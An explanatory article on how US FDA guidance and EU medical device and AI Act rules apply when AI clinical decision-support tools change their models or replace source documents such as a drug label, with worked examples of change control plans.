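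The system should also record which version of the model and of each document it used for every answer. If a label turns out to be faulty, the hospital can find the patients whose doctors received advice based on it. The FDA suggests that device makers consider how to track adverse events for each update, detect worse performance in particular groups of patients, and decide when to return to an earlier version.

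A hospital that uses a commercial model may not control when the model changes. In 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI*, a law firm's summary, reports that a device maker may need to monitor the underlying model as well as its own. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, a regulatory consultancy's summary, reports that the FDA asks specifically about updates by outside model developers. The FDA's options for monitoring include repeating the original tests, having independent clinicians review samples, and watching for gradual changes in performance. The FDA also asks whether AI agents could do some of this work.

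The paper proposes a "competency assessment" before release, which the FDA compares in broad terms to the training and evaluation of physicians. A company would first test the device on benchmarks and then confirm the results in clinical use. The usual approach is to test a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but in a passage quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the agency says the range for these devices may be too large for that to be practical. Companies don't have to follow these proposals, on which the FDA accepted comments until October 2026.

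### When the FDA treats the software as a device

US law excludes some decision support software from the definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from January, explains the four conditions, all of which the software has to meet:

1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or sensors.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as patient records, guidelines and drug labels.
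3. It supports the judgment of a health professional and does not replace it.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

A chatbot that recommends treatment to patients fails the third condition, so it is a device, although the FDA doesn't enforce its requirements for some lower-risk software. A tool for emergency decisions fails the fourth condition because the doctor is unlikely to have time to check its reasoning.

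A tool that shows a pharmacist the relevant part of the pitolisant label could meet all four. One of the guidance's examples is software that gives professionals recommendations consistent with the current version of a drug's label. The FDA adds that companies should keep the information up to date, display its source prominently and give users a way to reach the latest version, such as a link to DailyMed, a US government website for drug labels. If the software relies on a guideline, it should show the guideline's date or version.

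The FDA recommends that companies replace old documents in software outside the device rules, which they can do without the agency's permission. The guidance isn't legally binding, but software that still used the 2024 pitolisant label would no longer fit the FDA's example.

### Planning changes in advance

If the software is a medical device, the company generally needs a new FDA review before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has offered an alternative called a predetermined change control plan, in which the company describes future changes when it applies to sell the device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make those changes without another application.

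FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, explain how the company will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects. Under the December 2024 guidance, the company should set the passing score in advance and compare each new version of the device with both the original and the most recent version. If the new version fails and the company can't resolve the problem, it must not release the change.

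Comparing each update with the original device prevents a series of small losses from adding up. Suppose a company allows each update to lower accuracy by at most two percentage points. Five updates that each lowered accuracy by 1.5 points would all pass a comparison with the previous version, but together they would lower it by 7.5 points. The second update would fail a comparison with the original, because the total loss would already be three points.

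The FDA gives the example of software that monitors patients in intensive care and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The authorized plan allows the company to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided it still detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original. In one scenario, retraining also enables the model to predict instability before it begins. The plan didn't include prediction, so the company needs a new FDA review before it can sell the device for that purpose.

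### Is replacing a document like changing the weights?

Under the FDA's legal test, whether a change to a device needs a new review depends on what the change does. Much of the guidance on change plans is about retraining, but the test does not exempt a change just because the model's weights stay the same. Correcting a spelling mistake in a stored guideline would probably need only an entry in the company's quality records. Replacing the 2024 pitolisant label with the 2026 one could need a new review unless an authorized plan covers it, because the replacement changes the advice for children with cataplexy and an error could lead to a wrong dose.

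A company could write label updates into its plan. The plan might state that the company will take new labels only from DailyMed, ask the new version a fixed number of questions, and release it only if every children's dose is correct. A promise to add any future guidelines would probably be too vague, because the FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the company can test.

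The plan also has to keep the device within its intended use. If the FDA authorized a system only for adults, adding the children's section of a label could go beyond what the plan allows, even if the company just replaced one PDF with another.

### The rules in the EU

In the EU, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment can be a medical device under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. Rule 11 of the regulation puts such software in class IIa or higher, so an independent organization called a notified body must assess it. The manufacturer must inform this body of planned substantial changes to its quality system or its range of devices. For the highest-risk devices, the manufacturer also needs approval for any change that could affect safety and performance. These rules don't distinguish between changes to a model's weights and changes to the documents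 it uses.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that a notified body must assess. These systems need a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. A provider that planned for regular guideline updates and documented how it would test them would therefore be in a much better position than one that added them later. The Act also expressly exempts planned changes to systems that continue to learn after release. It is less clear whether replacing documents counts as learning, but the general definition already excludes changes planned in the first assessment.

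In July 2026, the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as triage of emergency patients, and from August 2028 to AI in products covered by other safety laws, such as medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these duties would not apply directly, so the August 2028 date may matter less for these devices. The Medical Device Regulation applies in the meantime.

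Once the AI Act's duties take effect, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system, including a hospital, will take on the legal duties of its provider. If a hospital adds its own children's guidelines to a system it bought for adult patients, that might count as a substantial modification, so it should first ask the provider which documents it may add.
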